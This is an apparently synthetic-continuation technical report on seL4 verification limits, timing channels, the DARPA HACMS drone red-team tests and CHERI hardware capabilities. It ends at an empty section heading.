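When a program uses an address, the processor checks whether the program may access it. The memory controller then translates the address into a physical location in the memory chips. Domas's *skitter-creek-bath-salts* explains that changing the controller's settings can make an address lead to a different location. The processor's check still succeeds, but the new location can be in a region that even the operating system's kernel normally can't see. Domas developed and tested the method on AMD's Family 16h processors.

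The finding is not a flaw in seL4. To use something similar against an seL4 system, an attacker would first need a way to change the memory controller's settings, such as through a driver with access to them. If they succeeded, the kernel could follow its specification exactly and still fail to isolate programs. For example, if an ordinary address in a program's own memory started leading to a CNode, the program could forge any capability.

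This would not disprove any of the theorems. Each has the form "if the assumptions hold, the property holds", and here an assumption is false, so the theorem gives no information about the property. The same applies if a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory, or if someone captures a vehicle and tampers with its circuit board. Engineers need other protection against these failures and attacks, such as error-correcting memory and firmware that locks the controller's settings at startup.

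### Timing channels

Processors can also leak information while working as their manuals describe. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Suppose a spying component shares a cache with a component that uses a secret key. The spy fills the cache with its own data, waits for the other component to run, and measures how long it takes to read that data again. A slow read means that the other component pushed the data out of the cache, which reveals something about the memory it used and possibly about the key. This kind of leak, called a timing channel, affects only the confidentiality theorem, because observing a delay doesn't let the spy change anything.

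Time protection is a set of kernel mechanisms for closing these channels. Sison (2026), in *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4*, describes three:

1. The kernel divides the larger caches, so that each component uses only its own part.
2. When it switches between components, it clears the smaller caches and other temporary state inside the processor core, which it can't divide.
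3. It then waits until a fixed time has passed, because the time needed for clearing depends on what the previous component was doing.

Researchers have implemented time protection in seL4 and tested it on Arm, x86 and RISC-V, but it needs hardware support. Heiser cites a 2018 study that found Intel and Arm processors kept some internal state that software could not clear, so a small timing channel remained. Later work on RISC-V added hardware support for clearing this state.

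Nobody has finished proving that seL4's time protection works. The researchers plan to avoid predicting exactly how long each instruction takes, which would be impractical on a modern processor. Instead, they want to prove that two isolated components never use the same part of a cache at the same time, that the kernel clears whatever the components take turns using, and that the waiting loop ends only when the clock reaches the right value.

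Sison's team first tried to record every address the kernel touched and check each one against the policy. This still disrupted the existing proofs in more than 685 places after the team had repaired others. The team has since switched to proving that the kernel's objects never refer to anything outside a fixed set of addresses. In June 2026 it was still working on this proof for the specification, before moving on to the C code.

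These proofs are for components that don't communicate, and communication makes the problem harder. For example, a sensor component might be allowed to send data to a classified component through shared memory, with nothing allowed to flow back. When the classified component reads the data, it can change what is in the sensor component's part of the cache. The sensor component can detect the change by timing its own reads, so information can flow back to it. Copying the data between separate areas of memory avoids this but is slow, and reserving part of the cache for shared data wastes space. Sison's group is now testing a RISC-V processor that can clear a chosen part of the cache. A designer who has to keep a key from an untrusted component can put the key on a separate processor that shares no cache with the component's processor.

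## What did the HACMS helicopter tests show?

Between 2012 and 2017, DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) tested whether formal verification could protect military vehicles from attackers. Engineers rebuilt much of the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. DARPA also hired a red team to test the aircraft by attacking them. The red team easily took control of both aircraft at the start, but could not do so after the rebuild.

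### The programme and its two aircraft

HACMS had an Air Team and a Ground Team. According to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*, the Air Team's project cost $18 million, ran for four and a half years and was led by Rockwell Collins, an avionics company. Trustworthy Systems supplied seL4, the software company Galois created programming languages, the University of Minnesota helped build tools for analysing designs, and Boeing provided the helicopter. The Ground Team applied similar methods to an army research robot and a heavy transport truck.

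Each team worked on two vehicles, as the programme's three managers explain in *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017). The researchers developed their methods on the first vehicle because all of them could study it. Boeing's engineers then applied the methods to the helicopter, whose software most of the researchers could not see.

The Air Team's research vehicle, the SMACCMcopter, was a commercial quadcopter with modified electronics and new software. The Unmanned Little Bird is much larger, at 32 feet long and 4,700 pounds. It has room for two pilots but can fly a whole mission by itself. Boeing based it on the H-6, a light helicopter whose piloted version US special operations forces have long used.

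The helicopter has two computers. The flight computer keeps it stable and steers it. The mission computer communicates with the ground station, runs payloads such as the camera, and sends navigation commands to the flight computer. The researchers later gave the quadcopter the same layout so that it would be a fair model of the helicopter. Outside commands can reach the flight computer only through the mission computer, so most of the security work went there.

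### How the red team broke the original software

The red team began with six weeks of unrestricted access to the original vehicles, including their source code. By February 2013 they had broken into all the research vehicles and taken control of them.

The quadcopter's radio link had no encryption. The red team connected to the aircraft in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and then flew the quadcopter themselves. Fisher and colleagues did not find this surprising. The manufacturer had probably cared more about ensuring that someone could always control the quadcopter than about keeping strangers out.

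According to DARPA's case study *HACMS*, Boeing's engineers were confident that the helicopter was immune to such attacks. Its mission computer ran 87,000 lines of C++ on Linux. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the red team compromised the helicopter within an hour by exploiting configuration and memory problems in third-party components. The mission software was a single large application with no internal barriers to contain the attackers, who then took over the flight computer. They could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere they chose.

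### Which attacks the engineers tried to prevent

The researchers assumed that the hardware worked correctly and that attackers would know everything about a vehicle, including its design and source code, but have no physical access to it. They focused on remote attacks because an attacker can use one against many vehicles at once.

*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* lists four requirements for the quadcopter's mission computer:

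1. It passes on commands from the ground station only if they are correctly authenticated.
2. It does not leak its encryption keys.
3. It sends no other messages to the flight computer.
4. Untrusted payload software, such as the camera's, cannot influence how the aircraft flies.

The designers assumed that an attacker might control the camera, its drivers and anything that arrived by radio. Cofer and colleagues counted any command from an authorised user as legitimate, even one that would destroy the aircraft, because they thought it a mistake to decide in advance what a military operator may do with a drone. The software therefore checks who sent a command and whether it has the right form, but not whether it is sensible.

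Cofer and colleagues concede that there is no straightforward defence against an attacker who can pass as an authorised user. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (Amorim, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which such an attacker opens a drone's parachute while it is still climbing. The same problem applies to an AI agent with permission to send commands, as a later section discusses.

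In their argument for the quadcopter, the designers also assumed that the encryption was strong, its code was correct, and nobody could guess the keys.

The engineers left jamming out of scope because software on the aircraft cannot stop someone with a powerful enough transmitter from drowning out a radio signal or flooding a receiver with messages. They could not guarantee that a command would arrive, so they required the aircraft to reject unauthorised commands and to follow a preset plan if it lost contact with the ground.

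### Rebuilding the mission computer

Engineers rarely get the chance to replace all the software on a working aircraft, so the HACMS engineers converted the helicopter's mission computer in steps and kept it working along the way. Boeing's engineers did most of the work, with some help from the researchers. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes four steps, using a simplified version of the real design.

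The engineers first moved the existing software, with its copy of Linux, into one virtual machine on seL4. This gave them a working system that they could start to split into separate parts. It did not make the helicopter any safer, because an attacker who broke into the virtual machine would still control everything in it.

The engineers then divided the software among several virtual machines. In the simplified design, one virtual machine communicated with the ground station and another handled navigation by camera, each with its own copy of Linux. A separate component gave both of them access to the network. The engineers kept the channels between components as narrow as they could. Smaller components give an attacker less to exploit, but they require more messages and more rewriting, so the engineers had to decide how finely to divide the software.

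In the third step, the engineers replaced some of the virtual machines with native components, which run directly on seL4. This removed Linux and its flaws from those parts of the system. They rewrote the communication, encryption and mission management software in Ivory, a language Galois developed for programs of this kind.

Ivory produces memory-safe C code, partly by leaving out features of C that often lead to errors. For example, an Ivory program can't do arithmetic on pointers or allocate memory while it runs, and every array has a fixed length. The program can still contain mistakes in its logic, such as a wrong formula for the distance to the next waypoint.

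Rewriting the camera software would have taken a lot of work, so the engineers left it on Linux and confined it to its own virtual machine.

In the fourth step, they worked out what they could conclude about the whole system. On the quadcopter's mission computer, for example, one component held the encryption keys, and only that component had a channel to the driver for the flight computer's network. Messages from the radio and the camera's virtual machine therefore had to go through it to reach the flight computer. If seL4 keeps the components apart and the encryption component works correctly, nothing else can read the keys, and only authenticated commands reach the flight computer.

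The engineers used software tools for part of the analysis. They described each design in AADL, a language for specifying how a system's hardware and software fit together. Each component had a contract stating what it assumed about its inputs and what it guaranteed in return. The engineers then used a tool named AGREE to try to prove that the whole system would meet its requirements if every component kept to its contract. AGREE did not check whether the components actually kept to their contracts, so the engineers had to establish that by other means, such as testing.

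The Unmanned Little Bird helicopter follows STANAG 4586, a NATO standard that lets any compliant ground station control any compliant drone. The standard gives stations different levels of control, so one might be allowed to turn the camera while another sets the route. The engineers used AGREE to verify that their design would not act on a message from a station whose level was too low.

Late in the programme, the engineers also rewrote the flight computer's outer control loops and its input and output code in Ivory. They added a geofence, a monitor that overrides other software to keep the aircraft inside a defined area.

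### What stayed unverified

The finished helicopter was a mixture of software with very different levels of assurance.

| Part of the helicopter | Software after the retrofit | Assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Mission computer's kernel | seL4 | Proofs for certain versions and processors |
| Communication, encryption and mission management | Ivory | Memory safety, but no proof that the logic is correct |
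| Geofence and detection of when the helicopter is on the ground | New high-assurance code | Proof of functional correctness |
| Network component | C, including existing library code | Careful programming |
| Camera software and data logging | Linux in separate virtual machines | None, and the designers expected flaws |
| Flight computer's operating system | VxWorks, a commercial product | No formal verification |
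| Flight computer's outer control loops, inputs and outputs | Ivory | Memory safety |

The engineers kept VxWorks because of the flight computer's hardware. Cofer and colleagues call this "not optimal" but acceptable, since the mission computer separates the flight computer from the outside world. The helicopter therefore depends heavily on the mission computer, because an attacker who got past it would face an ordinary operating system that has not been formally verified.

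An attacker might also have got in through the network component. The seL4 team argued that an attacker who controlled it could only change or insert network packets, and that these would fail the authentication check. That is true only if the driver or an IOMMU keeps the network hardware from overwriting other components' memory.

The tool that assembled the final software from the AADL description was mostly unverified too, although the researchers did verify the communication code it generated for seL4.

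The kernel's proofs did not fully cover the versions of seL4 that these aircraft needed. The quadcopter's mission computer had a 32-bit Arm processor and ran Linux in a virtual machine, and the version of seL4 for that setup still has no finished integrity proof. The helicopter's original mission computer had an x86 processor, and in 2018 the seL4 team listed current proofs only for Arm. If Boeing kept the x86 processor, the helicopter flew with a version of seL4 that had no finished proof. The versions share much of their code, so a proof of one is still some evidence about the others.

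### The attacks on the rebuilt aircraft

HACMS had three 18-month phases. In each phase, the researchers gave the red team a rebuilt version to attack. The red team had much more help than a real attacker could expect. Fisher notes in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that the team had the source code and documents and even took part in design meetings.

In the first phase, the red team had six weeks to attack the quadcopter by radio. By then the researchers had written about 80,000 lines of new code. They had proved that the software was memory-safe, that it dropped any message that was malformed or not authenticated, and that it eventually acted on every valid command it received. The red team did not find a way in. The test did not evaluate seL4, because the quadcopter still had only one computer, which ran a different operating system.

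The second phase tested seL4 directly. The helicopter first flew with seL4 in July 2015, and the red team attacked both aircraft, again for six weeks. They failed to break in remotely. The researchers also gave them root access (full administrator rights) to the Linux virtual machine that ran the camera software, so they could run any code there, as if they had already exploited a flaw in Linux.

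They still could not escape the virtual machine or disrupt the flight. In one test, they attacked from inside the virtual machine while the quadcopter was in the air. They destroyed the camera's vision software, but the quadcopter kept flying.

In the third phase, the researchers went beyond their original assumption that attackers could not touch the aircraft and looked at attacks by insiders and through the supply chain. Jason Graham, who led the helicopter's software work at Boeing, said in Nextgov's *How Do You Protect a Helicopter From a Hacker?* (2017) that a malicious maintenance worker could walk up to the helicopter before take-off and plug something in.

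The helicopter had a USB port for a drive that recorded flight data, and the red team built a device that would infect the data-logging software through it. Cofer described the attack at a briefing that McKenna (2017) covered in *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack*. On the original software, the virus spread to the camera controls and stowed the camera. The helicopter can use its camera for guidance, for example by locking on to a point on the ground and circling it, so losing the camera meant abandoning the mission. On the rebuilt software, data logging and the camera had separate virtual machines, and the virus did not spread beyond the data-logging one.

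The other attack came from the camera software, as if a supplier had delivered it with malicious code inside. The code tried to send the helicopter into airspace that was off limits for the test by changing its waypoints, the positions that make up its route, but this attack also failed.

In February 2017 the helicopter took off from a Boeing site in Mesa, Arizona, and flew a course around nearby hills while under both attacks. The attacks compromised some of its subsystems but did not affect the safety of the flight. In the earlier flight tests, the safety pilot had felt no difference in handling after the retrofit.

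Isolation did not remove all of the camera's influence, because the camera has to send positions to the mission manager for the helicopter to use it for guidance. The seL4 team acknowledged that an attacker in the camera's virtual machine could send the mission manager incorrect data, and said that the mission manager checks what it receives. This kind of check can reject a position outside the permitted area, but it would have much more trouble with a plausible false position, such as a point a few hundred metres from the real target. The helicopter could still end up circling the wrong place, although the geofence would limit how far such an attack could lead it.

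### The DEF CON trial

On 6 August 2021, DARPA took the quadcopter to DEF CON, a hacking convention in Las Vegas, and invited attendees to try to break in. According to Air Force Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*, nobody succeeded, and this was the first time DARPA had let anyone who wanted to try hacking the software do so.

A video at the event showed the same kind of attack on a quadcopter with conventional software. The attackers got in through an unpatched flaw in the camera software and overwrote the encryption keys that protected the link to the ground station. They then flew the quadcopter back to their own base. On the HACMS version, attackers could still crash the camera software or its whole virtual machine, but they could not reach the keys. The ground controllers could restore the camera by restarting the virtual machine remotely.

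The DEF CON trial is useful mainly because DARPA had not chosen the attackers. It adds less than Gernot Heiser suggested in his announcement to seL4's users, *seL4 defeats DEF CON hackers* (2021), which called the defeat comprehensive. The organisers had disabled the quadcopter's ability to fly, as safety rules required, so nobody tested it in the air. Air Force Magazine gives no figures for how many people tried or how long they spent. Some of them could have prepared, because the quadcopter's code had been public for years, but a convention is still a poor substitute for six weeks of full-time work by a professional team.

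### How the accounts differ

The results have had some influence on policy. Fisher notes that in the John McCain National Defense Authorization Act, Congress directed the Department of Defense to study methods from programmes such as HACMS. Many people know the tests only from DARPA's descriptions, which in several places contain stronger claims than the engineers' papers.

DARPA says the red team was "mathematically guaranteed" to remain stuck in the camera's part of the system. The seL4 team was more careful, writing that although they had theorems about the kernel and some about the tools that configure it, the connection to the security of the whole system "remains informal". People argued for that connection from the design, and no computer checked their reasoning. DARPA's wording is more accurate as a claim about escaping from a virtual machine than it would be about the whole helicopter,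 but even then the guarantee depends on the assumptions behind seL4's proofs.

DARPA also writes that the red team attacked the helicopter in flight "with two test pilots at the controls", and that the agency was confident enough to risk their lives. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* mentions one safety pilot on the February 2017 flight, required by the Federal Aviation Administration. That pilot did not touch the controls, because the helicopter flew the course autonomously. Two people may have been aboard, with only one serving as safety pilot. In either case, someone on board could switch off the autonomous system and take over, so the flight was less risky than DARPA's description implies.

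The engineers had rebuilt the software before the red team infected the helicopter, and it kept the virus from spreading. Nextgov wrongly reported that a second team deployed HACMS software after the infection "to regain control". The engineers describe no such step, and HACMS did not produce a tool for recovering an aircraft that an attacker has already taken over.

Some of the engineers' own statements also went too far. At the 2017 briefing, Cofer said the team had proofs that its systems had no vulnerabilities an attacker could exploit. In their paper, Cofer and colleagues claim only that their tools produce software that is provably secure against "many classes of cyber-attack". They also quote the red team's final report, which found the aircraft resilient against "most forms of attack", to a degree rare even among hardened systems in service. The red team reported no memory corruption,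 arithmetic faults or failures of isolation, but this finding applied only to the verified components they assessed.

The broadest and most recent claim comes from DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025), where the agency says its tools can prove the absence of exploitable vulnerabilities across nearly all of the department's existing and future systems. HACMS does not support this, because the engineers succeeded by choosing which software to verify and isolating the rest. Fisher and colleagues wrote in 2017 that fully verifying all software was well beyond what anyone could do. DARPA also lists practical drawbacks in the 2025 document, including a shortage of trained people, a steep learning curve and tools less polished than ordinary ones.

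### What a failed attack can show

Fisher told a reporter for Quanta Magazine's *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* (2016) that the red team's failure was "consistent with the theorem, but it's good to check". The theorem was already proved, so the attack tested whether it applied to the real system. The engineers might have left an extra channel between two components, the hardware might not have behaved as its manual described, or the unverified code around the kernel might have had a flaw that mattered. A successful attack would have exposed such a problem, but the failed attack shows only that this team didn't find one in the time it had.

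How reassuring that is depends on how likely the red team was to find any mistakes. They were clearly competent, since they had broken into the original helicopter within an hour. They also had the source code, and in the later tests they started with full control of a virtual machine on the mission computer. But a state intelligence service could spend years on the problem and could attack the hardware, which was out of scope. The red team's task was to take over or disrupt the aircraft. Neither the tests nor seL4's proofs give much assurance against an attacker who slowly learns the encryption keys through a timing channel. DARPA says nobody has ever hacked the rebuilt system, but very few people have had the chance to attack the helicopter.

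It is also hard to tell which changes made the aircraft more secure. The engineers added authentication, rewrote code in a memory-safe language, divided the software into components and put a verified kernel underneath, and the red team attacked the result as a whole. Encryption and authentication alone would have stopped the first attack on the quadcopter, in which strangers connected to it and gave it orders. Comparing the original and rebuilt aircraft therefore provides good evidence for the changes as a whole, but it doesn't measure how much formal verification contributed.

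The tests with root access come closest to isolating the kernel's contribution. The attackers were already past the encryption and could run any code they liked. The remaining barriers were seL4, its configuration and the few components the virtual machine could send messages to. An unverified microkernel with the same design might also have withstood six weeks of attack. The proofs are a reason to expect the same result against an attacker with more time, as long as the attack stays within what they cover.

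## How does CHERI enforce capabilities in hardware?

On the rebuilt Little Bird, seL4 isolated the camera software from the flight controls, but it did not protect parts of the camera software from each other. A flaw in one routine could still expose everything in the camera software's virtual machine to an attacker. CHERI adds protection within a program by making each pointer a capability, which the processor checks whenever the program uses the pointer.

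An ordinary processor's memory management unit limits each program to its own address space. Within that space, an instruction can use any address, however the program arrived at it. Chisnall (2025) compares this to the ambient authority of a Unix program running as administrator. If a C program adds the wrong number to a pointer, the processor reads or writes whatever is at the new address.

CHERI is a set of features that designers can add to different processor families (CHERIoT Platform, *CHERIoT Concepts*). The two versions most relevant to this report are Morello, an experimental 64-bit Arm processor, and CHERIoT, a 32-bit design for small embedded devices.

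### The parts of a capability

A CHERI capability is twice as wide as an ordinary pointer, plus one hidden bit. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) gives the widths as 128 bits on 64-bit processors and 64 bits on 32-bit processors. Bauereiss, Campbell and colleagues describe the layout on Morello in *Verified Security for the Morello Capability-enhanced Prototype Arm Architecture*.

| Field | Bits on Morello | Purpose |
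|---|---|---|
| Address | 64 | Where the pointer points now |
| Bounds | 31, plus 56 shared with the address | The range of memory the holder may use |
| Permissions | 18 | What the holder may do there |
| Object type | 15 | Whether the capability is sealed, and with which label |
| Tag | 1, kept separately | Whether the capability is valid |

Two full 64-bit bounds would not fit in this space, so CHERI compresses them. The address is normally inside or close to the bounds, so all three numbers usually begin with the same bits, which the capability can store once. The remaining bits of the bounds are encoded much like a floating-point number, with an exponent that sets how coarse the bounds are.

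*Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes CHERIoT's encoding, which uses nine bits for each bound and an exponent E. Both bounds must be multiples of 2^E bytes. A 500-byte buffer fits with E = 0, so it can start and end at any byte. A 100,000-byte buffer needs E = 8, so it must start and end at a multiple of 256. The memory allocator would round its size up to 100,096 bytes and leave the extra 96 unused, because the capability gives access to them too.

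The permissions include reading, writing and executing. Separate permissions control whether the holder can load and store capabilities. Without them, a program can copy a capability's bytes, but the copy has no tag and can't be used as a pointer. The draft standard from RISC-V International (2024), which maintains the RISC-V processor design, also has a permission that affects everything a program reaches through a capability. If the capability lacks this permission, any pointer the program loads through it loses its write permission. One program can therefore give another read-only access to a whole linked list without copying it.

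The tag distinguishes a capability from ordinary data. On a 64-bit processor, every aligned block of 16 bytes in memory has one tag. The tag has no address, so a program cannot write to it. If a program writes even one byte of the block with an ordinary instruction, the processor clears the tag.

In *The Arm Morello Evaluation Platform*, Grisenthwaite, Barnes and colleagues describe two ways Morello can store its tags. It can set aside just under 1% of memory for them, or use the bits that normally hold error-correcting codes. The second option gives up error correction, which Arm could accept because Morello is an experiment. A military vehicle would probably need both tags and error correction.

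### Provenance and monotonicity

A program can make a valid capability only from another valid capability, a rule called provenance. A second rule, monotonicity, prevents the new capability from having wider bounds or more permissions than the one it came from.

When the processor starts, it provides one or more root capabilities, which together cover all of memory and every permission. The startup software derives narrower capabilities from these and passes them to other programs, which can narrow them further. This is attenuation, as in seL4, but a CHERI program can do it with a single instruction, without calling the kernel.

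A CHERI program holds capabilities in its own registers and memory, whereas an seL4 program handles only slot numbers. The CHERI program can change any of a capability's bits except the tag. If a change would break the rules, the processor either raises an exception or clears the tag.

### A worked example

Suppose a program on a 64-bit processor has a 64-byte buffer at addresses 4096 to 4159. Its capability has a base of 4096 and a top of 4160, and allows reading and writing. The base is the first byte the program may use, and the top is one past the last. An access to *n* bytes at address *a* is within bounds if:

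base ≤ a and a + n ≤ top

To let a routine fill in only the second 16 bytes, the program copies the capability, moves the copy's address to 4112 and sets the length to 16. The new capability has a base of 4112 and a top of 4128, and the program passes only this one to the routine.

| What the routine tries | What happens |
|---|---|
| Write 8 bytes at 4120 | Succeeds, because the last byte is at 4127 |
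| Write 8 bytes at 4124 | Traps, because the last four bytes are out of bounds |
| Read 1 byte at 4128 | Traps, because the top is exclusive |
| Read 1 byte at 4111 | Traps, although the byte belongs to the original buffer |
| Move the address to 4132 and back, then read | Succeeds, because the processor checks bounds only on use |
| Set the length back to 64 | The result has no tag, so using it traps |

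CHERI allows the fifth case because C programs sometimes move a pointer slightly past the end of an array before bringing it back. If the address moves so far that the compressed bounds would decode differently, the processor clears the tag.

Now suppose the routine stores its capability in the 16 bytes from address 8192 to 8207, and that block's tag is set. An attacker who controls other code with write access to the block wants to redirect the capability to the start of the buffer, so they write 4096 over its first eight bytes. The bytes change, but the processor clears the tag. When the routine loads the capability and tries to use it, the processor traps. The same would happen if the attacker had written back the same bytes that were already there.

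A trap normally stops the program, so an attacker who can trigger the flaw can still cause a crash. A crash is much better than letting the attacker take control, but on an aircraft, somebody still has to decide what happens when an essential program stops.

The processor also enforces only the bounds it receives. If a program asks for 64 bytes and the allocator gives it a capability for 128, the program can use all 128. The processor does not check whether the values a program writes are correct, so a program can store a false waypoint anywhere it has permission to write.

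### Sealed capabilities and compartments

Designers can use CHERI to divide a program into compartments, each starting with capabilities for only its own code and data. Compartments have to call one another, but ordinary capabilities are not safe for this. If compartment A had an ordinary capability for compartment B's code, A could jump into the middle of a function and skip any checks at the beginning.

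A sealed capability avoids this problem. Its holder can store it and pass it on, but can't change it or use it to access memory. Unsealing it usually requires another capability with authority over its object type, but the processor automatically unseals a sentry, short for "sealed entry", when a program jumps to it. So A can enter B only at the address B's designer chose.

Morello lets a compartment seal a code capability and a data capability with the same object type. When a caller jumps to the pair, the processor checks that the types match and then unseals both. A caller therefore can't run one compartment's code on data sealed for another.

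After such a jump, the running code has capabilities that the caller lacked. This exception to monotonicity is safe only because control has passed from A's code to B's. B could still be a confused deputy if it uses its own capabilities on A's behalf without checking what A asked for.

Morello can also confine older programs, which use plain numbers as addresses. The processor checks each of their memory accesses against the Default Data Capability, a register that holds the bounds of a sandbox. This keeps the old code from accessing memory outside the sandbox but does not make it memory-safe inside.

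### Memory reused after it is freed

Bounds give a program spatial safety. They don't provide temporal safety, which means preventing the program from using an old pointer to memory that has since been reallocated. Without temporal safety, a program could free its 64-byte buffer at addresses 4096 to 4159 but keep a pointer to it. If the allocator then reused that memory for an encryption key, the old pointer would still have its tag and correct bounds, so the program could use it to read the key.

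CHERI has no equivalent of seL4's derivation tree to show where the copies of a capability are. *PICASSO* (2026) explains that, to revoke the old capability, software therefore has to search memory and registers exhaustively and clear the tag of each copy it finds.

Searching all of memory each time a program frees something would be far too slow, so allocators do it in batches:

1. When the program frees a buffer, the allocator puts the memory in quarantine and does not reuse it yet.
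2. Once enough memory is in quarantine, software searches for capabilities that point into it. The tags make this possible, because they distinguish pointers from numbers that only look like addresses.
3. It clears the tags of those capabilities.
4. The allocator can then reuse the memory.

Until the third step, the old pointer may still work, but it reaches only memory that nothing else is using. Morello's address tables help with the search by tracking where programs have stored capabilities. *PICASSO* proposes marking capabilities with "colours" so the protection can scale to millions of allocations.

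This method works better for freed memory than for withdrawing one program's access. The search finds capabilities by the addresses they cover, so it can't distinguish a copy that A passed to B from one that A kept. A designer who expects to withdraw access can instead give B a sealed capability for a routine that checks whether B still has permission, much like the forwarder from 1974.

### CHERIoT

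Microsoft designed CHERIoT for microcontrollers, the small processors in devices such as sensors and motor controllers. These often have no virtual memory, so the operating system can't give each program its own address space. CHERIoT instead uses capabilities to separate programs. According to CHERIoT Platform's *CHERIoT 1.0 Released!* (2025), the hardware traps on buffer overflows and on the use of freed memory, even in code written in assembly language.

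CHERIoT achieves temporal safety partly with a check that Morello lacks. The allocator marks memory as freed, and when the processor loads a capability that points to marked memory, it clears the capability's tag, which makes the capability invalid. A program therefore can't load a pointer to freed memory and use it, even if the search for such pointers hasn't reached it yet.

Calls between CHERIoT compartments go through a small piece of privileged code, the switcher. Rousseau, Georges and colleagues (2026), in *Griotte*, set out how it works in an idealised version of the system. Suppose compartment A calls B:

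1. A gives the switcher a sealed capability for one of B's entry points. Only the switcher can unseal it.
2. The switcher saves A's stack capability on a private stack that no compartment can access. The stack is the memory that holds a program's temporary data.
3. It gives B only the part of the stack that A isn't using, after filling that part with zeros.
4. It unseals the entry point, installs the capabilities for B's code and data, clears the registers that B doesn't need, and jumps to B.
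5. When B finishes, the switcher erases B's part of the stack, restores A's capabilities and returns to A.

This also lets A lend B some memory for a single call. CHERIoT programs can mark a capability as local, which means they can store it only in registers or on the stack. If a camera program lends an image buffer to a decoder this way, the decoder can keep the pointer only in those places, which the switcher erases when the call ends. CHERIoT has a stronger version that also makes every capability loaded through the lent one local. Without it, the decoder could load a pointer to other memory from the buffer and keep it.

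Each compartment has a fixed table of the entry points it may call, so a reviewer can see before the system runs which compartments can communicate. This matters because, as Rousseau and colleagues show, if compartment A lends one buffer to B and another to C, B can't reach C's buffer unless it can communicate with C. The tables therefore serve a similar purpose to seL4's capDL description. *CHERIoT RTOS* (Amar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes auditing tools intended to catch supply-chain attacks.

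CHERIoT's developers emphasise how little code needs full trust. Slides by Chisnall (2023) put the switcher at around 300 instructions, but that number doesn't cover the whole trusted computing base. The slides list three other trusted parts:

- The loader has access to all of memory while it sets up the compartments at startup.
- The scheduler decides which thread runs next. It can stop the system from working, but it can't read the registers or stack of a suspended thread.
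- The memory allocator, which is optional, sets the bounds of new buffers and marks freed ones.

The processor must also be correct. The switcher's small size is still useful, because the switcher is the only software that can access several compartments once the system is running, and proving a few hundred instructions correct is feasible.

### What the proofs cover

The main theorem about Morello is similar to seL4's authority confinement. Let R(s) be all the capabilities that the running code could obtain from state s, using its registers, the memory it can load from, and any narrowing or unsealing it has the authority to do. In 2022 Bauereiss and colleagues proved that if the code runs any sequence of instructions and reaches state s′, then:

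R(s′) ⊆ R(s)

The theorem needs no policy and applies to code written by anyone, including an attacker. It stops applying when the processor raises an exception or control passes to another compartment that has its own capabilities. It also assumes that no external debugger is connected, that software has disabled some experimental instructions for setting tags, and that virtual addresses keep mapping to the same physical memory.

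The researchers translated Arm's 62,000-line specification of the processor's instructions into 210,000 lines for Isabelle/HOL, the program that also checks seL4's proofs. An earlier proof in *Rigorous engineering for hardware security*, by Nienhuis, Joannou and colleagues, covered CHERI-MIPS, an academic design with a specification about a tenth as long. The main Morello proof took about 24 person-months, after a similar amount of preparation.

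The work found three security flaws in the specification before Arm manufactured the chip, and any chip that followed the specification correctly would have had them. One could have changed the upper part of a bound when a program narrowed a capability, which might have given the program access to memory outside the original range. Another would have let software fill memory with zeros without a capability for it, and the third allowed a jump to modify a sealed capability.

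*Morello-Cerise* (2025), a later proof, covers transfers of control between compartments. It shows that an example compartment on Morello stays protected even when arbitrary untrusted code runs around it. The result applies only to that example, so other compartments would need their own proofs.

These theorems are about the specification, and a chip can fail to follow it. Ploix and colleagues checked the design of CHERIoT-Ibex, an open-source CHERIoT processor, against CHERIoT's specification. They found around 30 bugs, four of which broke monotonicity. They then proved that the design reads and writes memory exactly as the specification requires when both start in the same state. Morello's hardware is much more complicated and has no comparable proof.

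Neither result covers timing channels. Morello won't speculatively use data from a load that fails a capability check, but Grisenthwaite and colleagues acknowledge that it does not address Spectre-type attacks, which leak data by manipulating a processor's predictions of what to run next. If a hardware fault sets the tag on a block of ordinary data, the processor will treat that data as a capability. RISC-V International's draft includes some checks for corrupted capabilities, but describes them as much less rigorous than error correction.

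The proofs don't establish memory safety inside a program, which also depends on the compiler, the allocator and any other software that sets the bounds. Isolation between compartments depends less on the compiler. If a supplier builds a malicious camera library with a malicious compiler, the library still can't create capabilities that its compartment had no way to obtain. The designer must still trust whatever sets up the compartments and handles calls between them.

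Some of that software also has proofs. Rousseau and colleagues verified an idealised switcher of about 150 lines of assembly. They assumed the loader worked correctly and left out the scheduler and allocator. *Rigorous Hardware-Software Codesign for Secure Compartmentalization on Embedded Devices* (Vijayaraghavan, 2025) sets out a plan for proofs of the CHERIoT operating system, its loader and a processor to run them.

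### How CHERI compares with seL4

*seL4 on Arm Morello* (Atkins and Atkins, 2023) explains that seL4 prevents programs from interfering with each other's memory and time, while CHERI prevents each program from misusing its own memory.

| | seL4 | CHERI |
|---|---|---|
| What checks a capability | The kernel, during a system call | The processor, on every use |
| What a capability refers to | A kernel object, such as a thread or an endpoint | A range of memory, or a sealed entry point |
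| What it isolates | Components in separate address spaces | Buffers and compartments within one address space |
| Finest division of memory | A page, usually 4,096 bytes | One byte, for small buffers |
| Control of processor time | Yes, in newer versions | No |
| How revocation finds copies | A record kept by the kernel | A search of memory |
| Main things to trust | The kernel, the initialiser and an ordinary processor | A CHERI processor, startup code, allocator and usually an operating system |

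The last row shows where CHERI most needs other protections on a large system. Its capabilities contain virtual addresses, and the operating system decides which physical memory those addresses map to. An attacker who controlled the kernel could therefore change which memory a capability reaches without altering the capability. CHERI can make a kernel such as Linux harder to break into, but the kernel is still a very large amount of code to trust.

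seL4 has the opposite weakness. A buffer overflow in the HACMS quadcopter's encryption component might have let an attacker send the flight computer whatever commands they liked, and every theorem about seL4 would still have been true. Ivory reduced this risk, but only for code that the engineers rewrote. CHERI could give similar protection to existing C code, which engineers would mostly just recompile.

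### Running seL4 on CHERI

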